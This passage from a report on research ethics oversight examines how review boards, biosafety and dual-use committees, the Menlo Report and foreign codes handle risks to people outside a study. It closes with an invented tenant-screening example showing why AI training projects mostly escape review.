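Research on a small, identifiable group is different because a board can identify some risks to non-participants without making science policy. A board that looked at the later Havasupai studies could have asked whether the papers had to name the tribe, without deciding whether the world should know more about inbreeding or schizophrenia. Seema Shah said at the workshop that boards can identify problems like the Havasupai case even if they can't solve them, and can sometimes refer them to others.

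### If not the boards, who?

Despite his objections, Hausman ended his 2007 article by saying that there was "a serious need for protections to third parties" and that representative institutions should make the policies. His points about policy, coverage and democracy are reasons to build something larger than a review board. His other points, that participants might lose protection and that boards might mix up their standards, concern problems inside a board, and careful rules could deal with much of that.

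The larger institution did not exist when Hausman wrote. Fourteen years later, OHRP recorded him listing the lack of an obvious alternative as a reason to use the boards after all. He still called the considerations against using them powerful and suspected that they would do the job badly, but he ended by asking what other institution could do it.

Resnik argued that if the boards did not judge risks to non-participants, lawyers and risk managers would. He warned that they would put protecting the institution above everything else, and that important research would never take place as a result. Jonathan Kimmelman, an ethicist at McGill, thought that only the boards could make researchers pay attention to non-participants, but he wanted the boards' role to be narrow. A board would ask whether a study endangers non-participants and, if so, whether someone else has a legitimate and effective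 way of managing the danger. The board would assess the researchers' own plan and have them revise it only if nobody else had such a way.

The Wisconsin board did something similar when it left the possible epidemic to others. But Kimmelman's test would also require a board to find out what people warned of a danger could do about it, since they may have no power to stop the operation.

### SACHRP's advice to boards

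Less than six months after the workshop, the health secretary's advisory committee, SACHRP, supported using the boards. SACHRP's *March 17, 2022 Letter to the HHS Secretary* advised boards to identify risks to people outside a study and try to minimise them, and offered its four characteristics of risk as a way to set limits. In practice, a board should concentrate on harms that are foreseeable, more than minimal, and closely connected to the research.

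The committee was most concerned about people who don't know they are at risk and cannot protect themselves. Its example was the sexual partner of someone testing a new barrier contraceptive. A board may look for a way to inform such people, or it may decide that telling them is impracticable or would harm the participant.

SACHRP would have boards ignore some serious and common harms because they are secondary. Its example is an experimental operation from which half of the patients will take a long time to recover. Their families may lose income or neglect other responsibilities, but SACHRP excludes these effects because they depend on each family's circumstances. It also excludes the disruption to a family when a participant has to travel far and stay for a long time. A better reason for both exclusions might be that patients can discuss such burdens with their families before agreeing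 to take part, whereas the contraceptive tester's partner may never hear about the study.

SACHRP did not ask for any change to the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects. It called the clause "a useful boundary" and told boards not to go beyond it, but its own examples do not always stay within it. One is a study of whether credit scores predict how well surgeons perform in training. SACHRP warns that this research could worsen discrimination against applicants from low-income families. But that would happen only if hospitals used the findings to choose their trainees, which looks like a long-range effect of applying knowledge.

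#### Relying on expert committees

SACHRP says the board should rely on or consult another committee where one has the necessary expertise and authority. Many institutions have a radiation safety committee, and those that work with recombinant DNA or other biological hazards have biosafety committees. Occupational health officials usually handle dangers to research staff.

*A Review of Clinical Trials Involving Genetically Modified Bacteria* (2024) shows how a biosafety committee can work with a research ethics board. A participant who swallows modified bacteria may shed them at home. The committee can check that the consent form describes the risks properly and advise the board on home care, waste disposal and the exposure of other people. The researchers can then give participants extra training. The board does not need its own microbiologist, but it does need to recognize that non-participants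 may be exposed and ask the committee about the risk.

This partly answers Hausman's worry about duplication. It works less well for risks that no specialist committee covers, such as a sexual partner's risk of HIV or a tribe's loss of reputation. The research ethics board will often have to judge those itself.

#### Standards and authority

SACHRP's advice is less satisfactory on standards. It asks boards to examine a danger that exceeds minimal risk, and to weigh the probability and magnitude of the harm against the benefits of the research while also considering the rights at stake. It sets no limit on how much danger a board may allow, so two boards could follow the advice carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same risk to a volunteer's neighbour. Hausman's demand for a separate standard for people who have not consented therefore remains unmet.

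It is also unclear whether a board may reject a study only because of the danger to outsiders. Hausman reads the approval criteria as unambiguously limited to subjects. SACHRP replies that nothing in the regulations specifically forbids a board to consider anyone else. Both can be true, but a researcher whose study meets every listed criterion could fairly ask what authority the board has to refuse it. A university could reduce the uncertainty by adopting its own policy, and SACHRP recommends that boards consider writing their review of these risks into policy.

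### Mission creep

People who oppose a wider role for boards often call it "mission creep", meaning that boards gradually take on duties beyond their original one. The complaint has some basis. SACHRP acknowledges that critics accuse boards of taking responsibility "for all things ethical", and that boards sometimes handle financial conflicts of interest, medical privacy rules and ethics training. Each extra duty takes time away from participants and can delay research. Leslie Wolf, a law professor at Georgia State University, said at the workshop that communities as well as researchers may be angry when a board blocks a study they care about.

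SACHRP answers that these concerns are legitimate but do not justify ignoring people whom research may hurt. It argues that the rules change slowly, and that those who protect research participants should also respond to changing public expectations and ethical standards. To limit the extra work, it relies on the minimal-risk threshold, the requirement of a close causal connection, and other committees.

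The limits are the convincing part of this answer. A board that follows them can skip most studies quickly, since few interviews or blood tests put a neighbour at more than minimal risk. But the limits depend on how a board judges causal proximity, and one that wanted to consider more distant harms could use the credit score example to justify it.

SACHRP also argues that protecting outsiders falls within the boards' remit partly because many boards already do it. That will not persuade critics worried about mission creep, because they object to boards doing things the rules do not require. The better argument is that this duty is close to the work boards were created for. A danger that passes from a participant to the participant's partner has far more to do with protecting people from research than a university's ethics training does.

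### What boards do now

It is unclear how many boards now consider risks to outsiders. People who know the system well have conflicting impressions. SACHRP says that boards "regularly" consider these risks, but cites no survey. Kimmelman told the workshop that boards and researchers seldom think about the issue, and OHRP's summary of his talk gives no figures.

They may both be partly right. Kimmelman noted that many trials exclude breast-feeding mothers, require barrier contraception or put participants in quarantine. Boards often see these precautions and may approve or strengthen them without asking in general who else a study might harm. Such a board would probably catch a danger to a fetus but might well miss the risk to visitors in another of Nelson's examples, a student dormitory where researchers have connected the showers to recycled wastewater.

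Boards also vary in how they handle familiar risks. SACHRP found that they differ on whether to treat a participant's pregnant partner as a research subject. Either way, it wanted boards to at least require her permission before anyone contacted her or used information about her pregnancy.

Fernandez Lynch suggested that researchers tell the board in each application whether their study affects any third parties and how they plan to protect them, a simple change that would also produce some evidence. Nir Eyal warned against creating a "draconic" system before anyone knows what is needed. Kimmelman wanted researchers to collect more information on harm to third parties during studies, because people who aren't looking for it may never see it.

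### The fate of the advice

SACHRP could only advise. HHS's *SACHRP Recommendations* states that the committee's documents do not represent the department's official views or policies. The page includes the health secretary's replies to five of the committee's letters from 2004 to 2007 but none to later letters, so the lack of a reply to the March 2022 letter is only weak evidence that HHS rejected the advice. But HHS has not written the advice into the Common Rule, so boards can choose whether to follow it.

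HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025, after 22 years. Bourque and Hesse (2025), in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*, called its apparent end a "remarkable" development in federal policy. Boards can still consult its advice on non-subjects in PRIM&R's online archive, *SACHRP Committee*, but the committee can no longer clarify how close a causal connection has to be or how much risk to a neighbour is too much.

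OHRP could still issue guidance on these questions, but it has fewer people to write it. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the office shrank to about 10 staff in the spring of 2025, compared with about 40 at full staffing. Those employees also oversee the boards.

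## Reviews outside the Belmont framework that consider the public

At the 2021 workshop, Hausman asked what institution other than the review boards could protect people outside a study. Some areas of biology had been overseen by such an institution since the 1970s. In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria could spread or make people ill. That October, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to advise it on the danger. NIH issued its first guidelines in 1976, two years before the National Commission told review boards to leave long-range effects out of their decisions.

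Research oversight as a whole therefore does not ignore the public. Review boards largely do, but the same university may have another committee that exists largely to protect people who have never heard of the research.

### Recombinant DNA and biosafety committees

A laboratory comes under NIH's guidelines because of what it makes, whether or not it studies people. The guidelines are meant to prevent harm such as a modified bacterium escaping and infecting laboratory workers, their families or strangers, or damaging the local environment. In the 1976 version, NIH banned the experiments that looked most dangerous and required stricter containment for others with a higher estimated hazard. It relaxed the rules as biologists gained experience. The advisory committee later reviewed gene therapy trials, until NIH ended that role in 2019 and made the committee a general adviser on new biotechnology.

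Local institutional biosafety committees do most of the reviews today. Each has at least five members, and at least two must come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The outside member of a research ethics board has no such duty. A biosafety committee can refuse a project or require better containment, and an institution that ignores the guidelines can lose NIH funding.

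The committees also work more openly than review boards. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, institutions must report significant problems, violations and research-related illnesses within 30 days. They must immediately report any spill that exposes someone or, in a high-containment laboratory, any spill that may have exposed someone. Since June 2025, they have also had to post committee meeting minutes online, which the Common Rule does not require of review boards.

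It is hard to tell how much harm these reviews have prevented. Nobody has shown that a recombinant organism caused an epidemic, though some people suspect that the virus behind COVID-19 was engineered. But if the experiments of the 1970s were never as dangerous as biologists feared, the public would have been safe even without the committees.

A clearer weakness is that the NIH guidelines cover modified and synthetic DNA rather than dangerous organisms in general, because NIH was reacting to one technique. A laboratory that grows unaltered tuberculosis bacteria may endanger its neighbours more than one that adds a harmless gene to a bacterium, but the guidelines were written only for the second kind of work. Separate federal rules cover the most dangerous agents, and some committees voluntarily review other hazards.

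In August 2026 NIH proposed to close this gap, half a century after it opened. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural microbes that cause disease in humans, along with toxins and prions. It would also apply to research funded by others at any institution that receives NIH money. However, it would cover only laboratory research with a known or potential risk to human health, and it would exclude modified plants. NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

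### Research that someone could misuse

A biosafety committee mainly asks whether an organism could escape the laboratory. Reviewers of dual-use research, whose results could be misused, also have to ask what a stranger might do with the published method. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) trace US policy on dual-use research to a 2004 National Research Council report, which recommended reviewing "experiments of concern".

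The hardest early case involved two teams that had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the federal advisers who examined the teams' papers first recommended publishing them with some details removed. When that proved unworkable, they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They favoured publication, and both papers appeared in 2012. The review came too late to do much about the risk of an accident, because the viruses already existed.

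Later rules applied at an earlier stage of the process. A 2012 policy covered federally funded work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and a 2014 policy gave universities their own duties. In 2017 the government added a special review for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that critics said this review was largely secret and did not cover projects without US government funding.

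The 2017 review also depended on funding agencies to flag their own grants. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, writes that the panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also says that NIH-funded coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology should have gone to the panel but never did. NIH officials have disputed that the work met the definition. The disagreement shows the weakness of relying on agencies to flag their own grants, since an agency that has already decided to fund an experiment has little reason to classify it as dangerous.

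In May 2024 the government announced a single policy to replace the earlier ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

The people who would have to apply the policy were more critical. Gillum, Knight and Vogel held a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, scientists and compliance staff. The participants supported the policy's goals, and their complaints were mostly practical. They could not tell which research the policy covered, and one said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". They expected universities to interpret the same rule differently. They also objected to the cost of new administrative work, which the government did not fund, and worried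 that research might move to places with less oversight. Because the organisers invited the participants, the workshop can't show how common these views are.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend possible "dangerous gain-of-function" research (roughly, experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and to revise or replace the policy. Gillum and colleagues describe the policy as rescinded from then on. Its formal replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026.

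The new policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of only adding a review. The ban covers research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one.

Suppose a university virologist wants to learn which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Before applying for a federal grant, the virologist must state in writing whether the project may meet the definition. Because easier spread is one of the seven outcomes, the virologist and a university committee of at least five life science experts must then write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If an agency considers funding the project, the virologist and the committee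 must write a full assessment, with a plan for changing the experiment to keep it outside the banned category. The agency passes the assessment to a single federal review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days.

This proposal would almost certainly fail, because its aim is to create a virus that spreads more easily. If a different project unexpectedly produces such a virus, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise or report the problem can lose their grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

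The harms that count are damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The definition explicitly includes an "information hazard", information that could itself help someone do harm. A university may therefore have one committee that must consider how outsiders could misuse a finding, while under the long-range effects clause its review board should not. That clause therefore cannot be justified simply by claiming that such harms are impossible to review. Dual-use reviewers do have an easier task in one respect, because nearly everyone agrees that an epidemic is bad, whereas people disagree about whether a change in welfare policy is.

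Even this policy may leave out a very small chance of a very large epidemic, such as the one feared from the monkey-liver transplant. It defines the "potential" for an outcome as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

#### Gaps and costs

The ban applies only to federally funded research. If a foundation pays for a similar experiment at a university with federal life sciences grants, the university has to identify and report it but doesn't have to stop it. The government encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent checks. An interagency group is to explore ways of managing privately funded research, but according to the policy, a complete ban would need legislation.

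The new review body is more independent than the old arrangement, since an agency no longer judges its own grants alone. But the agencies set it up, its members include officials, and it only makes recommendations. Universities are encouraged, but not required, to put local residents on their committees, so the people living beside a laboratory have no guaranteed say.

Microbiologists object more to the research the policy stops than to gaps in what it covers. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the ban to make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Gillum and colleagues describe the underlying scientific dispute. Some researchers argue that safer substitutes,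 such as less hazardous viruses, could provide many of the same benefits, while virologists reply that substitutes often behave differently from the viruses they replace.

Lipsitch now complains of uncertainty about how the policy will be implemented. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a summary published by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), he says that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

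Some evidence suggests that restrictions are already excessive. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that agencies had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is surprising that it dominates a list of possible pandemic threats. Some of the paused projects concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. A paused project may still be allowed to resume, but the laboratory may lose staff and samples while it waits.

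NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends the suspension, and lets agencies begin processing the flagged projects, once the new review body and the agency's guidance are both in place. The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage allows 180 days for guidance. In mid-November 2026, as the 120 days ran out, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers that the flagged projects were on hold.

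### The Menlo Report and Encore

Computer security research can endanger people even when it involves no dangerous organism or human subject. For example, researchers may study criminal networks by watching software that has infected strangers' computers. The *Menlo Report* of 2012 adapted research ethics to such work. *Ethics governance development* (Finn and Shilton, 2023) describes how a group of computer scientists, US government funders and lawyers produced the report, drawing on past controversies in the field.

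The group kept Belmont's three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. In practice, researchers should start by identifying everyone with a stake in the project, not only the people they are studying. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013), a companion to the report, addresses harm to people "either directly or indirectly". That includes harm to a household whose internet connection fails during an experiment, even if the researchers never learn anything about its members.

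Under the fourth principle, researchers should also be open about what they do, so that others can hold them to account. *Respect for Law and Public Interest*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, suggests as a rule of thumb that researchers ask whether they would be comfortable seeing their procedures described on the front page of their local newspaper. This test helps catch procedures that researchers would be embarrassed to disclose, but a researcher with few qualms will pass it easily.

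#### How Encore worked

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) describes a system that used ordinary web users' browsers to find out which websites governments block. Website owners who supported the project added a small piece of code to their pages. When someone opened one of these pages, the code made their browser silently request material from another site, such as YouTube, and report to the researchers whether the request had succeeded. If requests from one country kept failing, that country's government was probably blocking the site.

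According to Lantern, a collection of summaries of censorship research, at least 17 website operators installed the code, and over seven months the researchers collected measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries. More than 100 measurements came from each of several countries, including Iran, Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Most of the people who supplied the measurements presumably didn't know they had.

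The danger was that a government might notice a visitor's computer trying to reach a forbidden site and punish the visitor. Before launching the project, the researchers consulted Georgia Tech's review board. The board declined to review Encore because the project was not human-subjects research under the Common Rule, as Bit by Bit's *Encore* recounts. That reading is defensible, since the researchers wanted information about the network, not its users. Narayanan and Zevenbergen, in *No Encore for Encore*, likewise found that the project did not have human subjects under the standard definition, and that it had significant benefits.

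However, the web users were not bystanders in the usual sense, because Encore could not have worked without their browsers. By Walen's test, the researchers were using these people. The users had one of the strongest claims to be asked for consent, but they fell outside the definition that would have triggered a review.

#### The conference's dilemma

The question then went to the programme committee of SIGCOMM 2015, a leading conference on computer networks. Lantern's summary of Narayanan and Zevenbergen lists three objections from committee members: users might face reprisals in countries without due process, most users would probably not have agreed to take part, and the requests did not reflect anything they had meant to do.

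On the first objection, Lantern reports that the researchers limited the list of sites to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, because many ordinary web pages already contain buttons or videos from those companies. An official reading the records would have had trouble telling an Encore request from normal browsing. This must have reduced the risk a good deal, though that protection depends on a suspicious official knowing how web pages work and giving the user the benefit of the doubt. It does not answer the objection about consent.

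The committee accepted the paper but printed an unusual statement on its first page. The committee wrote that it would have rejected the paper without review if the researchers had not consulted their review boards, or if the boards had found the research unethical. The researchers had consulted their boards, and the boards had not found the research unethical. The committee thus took some reassurance from the boards' involvement, even though Georgia Tech's board had never judged the danger. By the time the committee examined the research itself, the researchers had already collected the data.

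The statement also attributed the controversy largely to the lack of widely accepted rules for censorship experiments. The Menlo Report had been out for three years, and applying its principles would have brought the users into the discussion at the start. But no committee was responsible for applying them, and researchers who ignored them faced no set penalty.

The principles would not have settled the case either. Respect for law is hard to apply when the law imposes censorship, and the public interest in exposing censorship may conflict with the safety of the person whose browser is used to expose it. Asking for consent would have let users in Iran refuse, but a record of their agreement might also have been used against them. A reviewer would still have had to decide how much danger was acceptable, possibly country by country. According to Lantern's summary of another 2015 article on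 the subject, university review boards are not equipped for this.

### Ethics codes outside the United States

Other countries' ethics codes are more explicit than the Common Rule about people outside a study. In its 2022 advice, SACHRP noted that several of them refer, directly or indirectly, to duties to non-subjects and their communities.

Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2) includes the welfare of groups in its principle of concern for welfare. It recognises that a group may benefit from the knowledge a study produces but may also suffer stigma, discrimination or damage to its reputation. It also requires researchers to engage with Indigenous communities when a study is likely to affect their welfare. Under such a rule, the scientists who studied the Havasupai would have had to engage with the tribe as well as with the people who gave blood.

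Australia's National Statement explicitly mentions risks to non-participants. Its examples have included relatives who learn of a serious genetic disorder and communities exposed to infection. The international guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) concentrate on groups. The 2016 edition warns that findings can stigmatise a population, for example by suggesting that it has a high rate of alcoholism.

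Under the 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, researchers should compare the risks to the people and groups involved in the research with the benefits to them and to others affected by the same condition. The comparison therefore includes benefits to outsiders but not risks to them, much like the federal test that the Belmont Report described. However, the declaration also covers the environment. Researchers should design and conduct studies to avoid or minimise environmental harm, and should strive for sustainability.

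The summary of expectations in *South African Ethics in Health Research Guidelines* (2024), issued by South Africa's Department of Health, has the same imbalance. It requires that harm to participants be "balanced against the likelihood of benefit to the individual and/or society". The guidelines, which are binding on health research in the country, also have a section on "collectivities", meaning groups with an identity of their own, and sample consent wording about risks to identifiable populations. But in March 2025 the authorities removed the section on heritable genome editing until they could consult more widely. Future children have the most at stake in such research, and they cannot be asked for consent.

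These codes let committees consider the interests of more people, but mostly don't change which projects need review. A committee in Toronto or Sydney that receives a blood study can ask about the donor's relatives, but it will not normally receive a project that involves no human participants, data or tissue, even if the project could endanger many people.

### Listed hazards and new ones

Biosafety and dual-use reviewers, by contrast, can consider the whole public, but only if a project involves certain kinds of hazard.

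| Review | What triggers it | Whose harm counts | Who decides | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committees | Modified or synthetic DNA | Laboratory staff, the public, the environment | A local committee, under NIH rules | Yes |
| 2026 pathogen policy | A biological agent and one of seven outcomes | Society, including farming and the economy | The university, a federal review body and the funder | Yes, if it needs federal money |
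| Menlo Report | Computing research that may harm people | Anyone with a stake | Researchers, or a board or conference that adopts it | Not on its own |
| Codes such as Helsinki and TCPS 2 | Research on participants | Mainly participants, with some duties to groups | An ethics committee | Yes, where law or funders give it force |

A researcher can check a list in a few minutes, and a committee can recruit people who understand the hazards on it. But someone has to recognise a danger before adding it. A recent example is mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms, which in theory could threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one, and scientists disagree about whether to ban the research yet. The older dual-use rules started from lists of known agents, so they were a poor fit for an organism that did not exist. The 2026 policy covers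 mirror organisms in a footnote to the first of its seven outcomes.

In that policy the government says it has moved from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". This is partly true. The policy no longer depends on a list of pathogens, so it can cover a germ that nobody has thought about before, but it still applies only to the life sciences and to seven listed outcomes. The biosafety officers in Reno had already complained that the 2024 policy was vague, and the wider definition leaves even more to the judgement of whoever applies it, so two universities could more easily disagree.

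A broad definition can also deliberately exclude some work. Under the 2026 policy, researchers may use software to design a new form of biological agent, provided the work is purely computational and involves no country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The ban and the review begin when someone proposes to make the agent. For the design stage, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

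## Why most AI training projects fall outside research ethics review

Neither the biosafety committees nor the 2026 pathogen policy would cover a university team that trains an AI model to score loan applications or rank job candidates. Such a team is most likely to deal with the research ethics board, which applies the Common Rule. The board may have to settle five questions about a project: whether it is covered research, whether it involves a participant, whether it is exempt, whether the risks to participants are reasonable, and which effects the long-range effects clause removes. Many AI projects drop out of review at one of the first three questions. In answering the last two, the board leaves out the people whom the finished model will score or rank.

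In an invented example, a team wants to predict which applicants for rented flats will fall behind with the rent. A property company gives it several hundred thousand old tenancy records, after removing names and other details that would readily identify the tenants. The team pays 40 raters to read landlords' notes and label each one, for instance as a late payment or a dispute over repairs. Some of the notes describe violence, and each rater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious distress. Letting agents later use the model to screen 2 million applicants. Compared with the agents' old methods, it wrongly rejects an extra 1 percent of them.

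The expected number of raters harmed is 40 × 1/1,000, or 0.04. The expected number of extra applicants wrongly rejected is 2,000,000 × 0.01, or 20,000. Serious distress may well be worse than losing a flat, but even if each case were as bad as a thousand wrongful rejections, the applicants' total loss would still be 500 times the raters'.

### Federal money and generalizable knowledge

Whether the current Common Rule covers a project usually depends on who funds it. If the tenant-screening team works for a software company that spends its own money, the rule does not apply. A university team with a private grant may still go to the board, but usually only because the university chooses to send it. A team with a federal grant has to go on to the next question.

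Much AI work falls outside ethics review because it is privately funded. PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022), a blog post by Elisa Hurley, lists commercial ownership of the data as the first of three reasons why so much AI research escapes review. Even in medicine, where people might expect the most oversight, private money funds the development of most machine-learning applications, according to *Broadening the Ethical Scope* (Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss, 2022).

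The project also has to be research designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) treats building a tool as outside this definition if the team will use the algorithm only on the original data. If the team intends to apply it to other people, SACHRP compares the work to developing a diagnostic test and calls for the same degree of oversight. By that standard the tenant-screening project is research, because the team plans to use the model on other people. That plan brings the project under the rule, but the rule still doesn't cover the people the model will be used on.

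Researchers may not see training an algorithm as a systematic investigation. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), the record of a workshop held that September, includes an example from Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech. In her example, investigators train an algorithm on old, de-identified data to predict how much people eat while watching television. Jenkins called this a systematic investigation, but expected the investigators to say they were simply training their algorithm.

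### The people in the data

The tenants in the old records aren't participants if nobody can readily identify them, however many records the team uses. If the team adds eviction cases from public court files that name the tenants, those tenants are identifiable, but they probably aren't participants either, because they can hardly expect the files to stay private. If the team matched the court files to the old records to identify the tenants in them, it would be generating identifiable private information, and those tenants would become participants.

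The rule therefore relies on people being hard to identify, but identifying them is getting easier. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million search queries from more than 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Two reporters needed only a few days to find one of the users, a woman in Georgia, according to Mary Gray's essay *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* in Issues in Science and Technology. AI makes it easier to match data to people in this way. At the workshop, Benjamin Silverman, a psychiatrist who chairs a review board at Mass General Brigham, said it may no longer be possible to truly de-identify data. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years, and in 2022 SACHRP said this was overdue.

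Stronger protection for people in the data could leave people outside it worse off. Silverman raised the possibility of asking everyone in a large dataset for consent, but warned that the people who agreed would be less representative and the resulting models more biased. In the tenant-screening example, people who had been through an eviction might be especially likely to refuse. The training data would then include fewer tenants like them, and the model might make more mistakes about applicants with similar histories.

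### The paid raters

A human subject is someone *about* whom a researcher obtains information. The raters are the only people the team deals with directly, but the information they supply is about landlords' notes. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that people hired online to label data are better understood as extra research staff. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody considers them human subjects for doing so, though they would be if supplying information were enough.

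Review boards disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Whittier College's board has said that interviews about things, products or policies may not count, while under Loyola University's guidance, any study that interacts with people and publishes the data does. The same 40 raters could therefore be participants at one university and not at another. Researchers seldom report raising the question. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, of which only 14 mentioned a board's review or an exemption.

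Whether a rater is a participant can also depend on the analysis. If the team compared the labels of raters who had once been evicted with those of other raters, it would be studying the raters, which would make them participants. But researchers can avoid review by dividing the work. One team collects the labels and publishes them with an anonymous code for each rater. A second team, which never meets the raters, analyses how each of them behaves. It might be that neither study needs review, although a single study that did both would. One group of researchers has already done something similar, using published datasets with anonymous worker codes to train models to predict which worker had written a passage.

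Kaushik and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by extending the definition to researchers who release such information, and by having boards review a series of related studies together. For raters who only label data, they would rely on employment law and workplace safety rules. This is reasonable because reading about violence all day is an occupational hazard whether or not the employer is a researcher, but a board may then have no authority to weigh even the 0.04.

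### Exemptions

Even if the board treats the raters as participants, the rule exempts brief, harmless tasks for consenting adults, such as puzzles or online games, if the researchers keep the answers anonymous or if disclosure could not reasonably hurt anyone. Reading about violence may not be harmless, so this project might not qualify for the exemption. A project whose raters labelled pictures of furniture probably would.

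The exemptions for existing data are broader. Researchers may use identifiable private information without further review if it is publicly available, or if they record it without identifiers and do not contact or re-identify the people concerned. So if the property company had left the names in the data, the team could have qualified by leaving them out of its own files. SACHRP thinks these two exemptions can cover much AI research, though nobody wrote them for that purpose. It concludes that much of this research complies with the rules but may not protect people well. If HHS widens the exemptions for low-risk research, which it is considering, more AI projects may become exempt.

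Another exemption covers federal projects that study or improve public benefit programmes, including the procedures for obtaining benefits. If a federal agency tried the screening model on applicants for public housing and recorded what happened to them, the applicants would probably be participants, because the agency would be collecting information about them. The project could still be exempt, though the agency would have to list it on a public website before starting.

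### The two numbers

If the project reaches the board with the raters as participants, the board can consider the risk to them and require the team to warn them, remove the worst notes or pay for counselling. Halving that risk would lower the expected number of raters harmed from 0.04 to 0.02. Changing the model to prevent just one in a hundred of the wrongful rejections would spare 200 applicants, but the board has no duty to look for such a change.

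The board leaves out the 20,000 applicants for two separate reasons. It weighs risks to subjects, and the applicants are not subjects. The long-range effects clause, which the National Commission wrote in 1978, also excludes the effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research. Deleting the clause would therefore not be enough to include the applicants. The clause changes the result only if the model later wrongly rejects one of the raters, who are subjects but whose loss the board should leave out because of the clause.

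| People | Possible harm | Are they participants? | May the board weigh the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants in the old records | Loss of privacy if someone identifies them | No, if the records are de-identified | Usually not |
| 40 raters | 0.04 expected cases of serious distress | Boards disagree | Yes, if they are participants and the project is not exempt |
| 2 million applicants | 20,000 expected wrongful rejections | No | No |

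SACHRP expects most boards to read the clause as ruling out protection against group harms from profiling or from models that reinforce existing bias, though it could be argued that a letting agent's decision next month is not "long-range". Using public or de-identified data doesn't change this, because the clause concerns what people do with the findings. Private funding might, because a university that reviews a privately funded project by choice could tell its board to consider the applicants, unless it has agreed to apply the federal rule to all its research.

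Even in a project that uses identifiable data, the board would have little to assess. SACHRP expects that such research would usually count as minimal risk, qualify for expedited review and obtain a waiver of consent. When researchers do need consent, SACHRP points out that they must describe foreseeable risks only to the participant, but benefits "to the subject or to others". Researchers could therefore tell a rater that the model will help landlords choose reliable tenants without mentioning the applicants who will be wrongly turned away.

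The applicants would count as human subjects if the team studied them, for example in a trial that assigned some applicants to the model and others to a human agent, and followed both groups. Unless an exemption applied, the board would then have to ask whether the risk of a wrongful rejection was reasonable. The board would have no role once the trial ended and letting agents used the same model on similar applicants without collecting data for research.

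Hurley describes an algorithm that caused this sort of harm. Hospitals and insurers used it to decide which patients would benefit from more intensive care. Its designers used past spending on a patient as the measure of need. Black patients tended to have less spent on them than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were and they received less care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported the problem in 2019, when the algorithm was already in wide use. Reviewers who considered only the privacy of the patients in the training data would have had no reason to ask about spending.

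### What officials and boards have said about AI

In October 2022, seven months after advising boards to consider people outside a study, SACHRP approved a paper on AI in which it expected less of the boards. The paper says that many foreseeable harms extend far beyond any one institution, and that the federal government could address them better because separate local policies would protect some people and not others. SACHRP asked the health secretary to find ways for affected groups to discuss their interests with officials. It also wanted HHS to consider predictable benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. HHS would then consider these effects before a board saw the project. This would cover projects that no board ever sees, but not privately funded ones.

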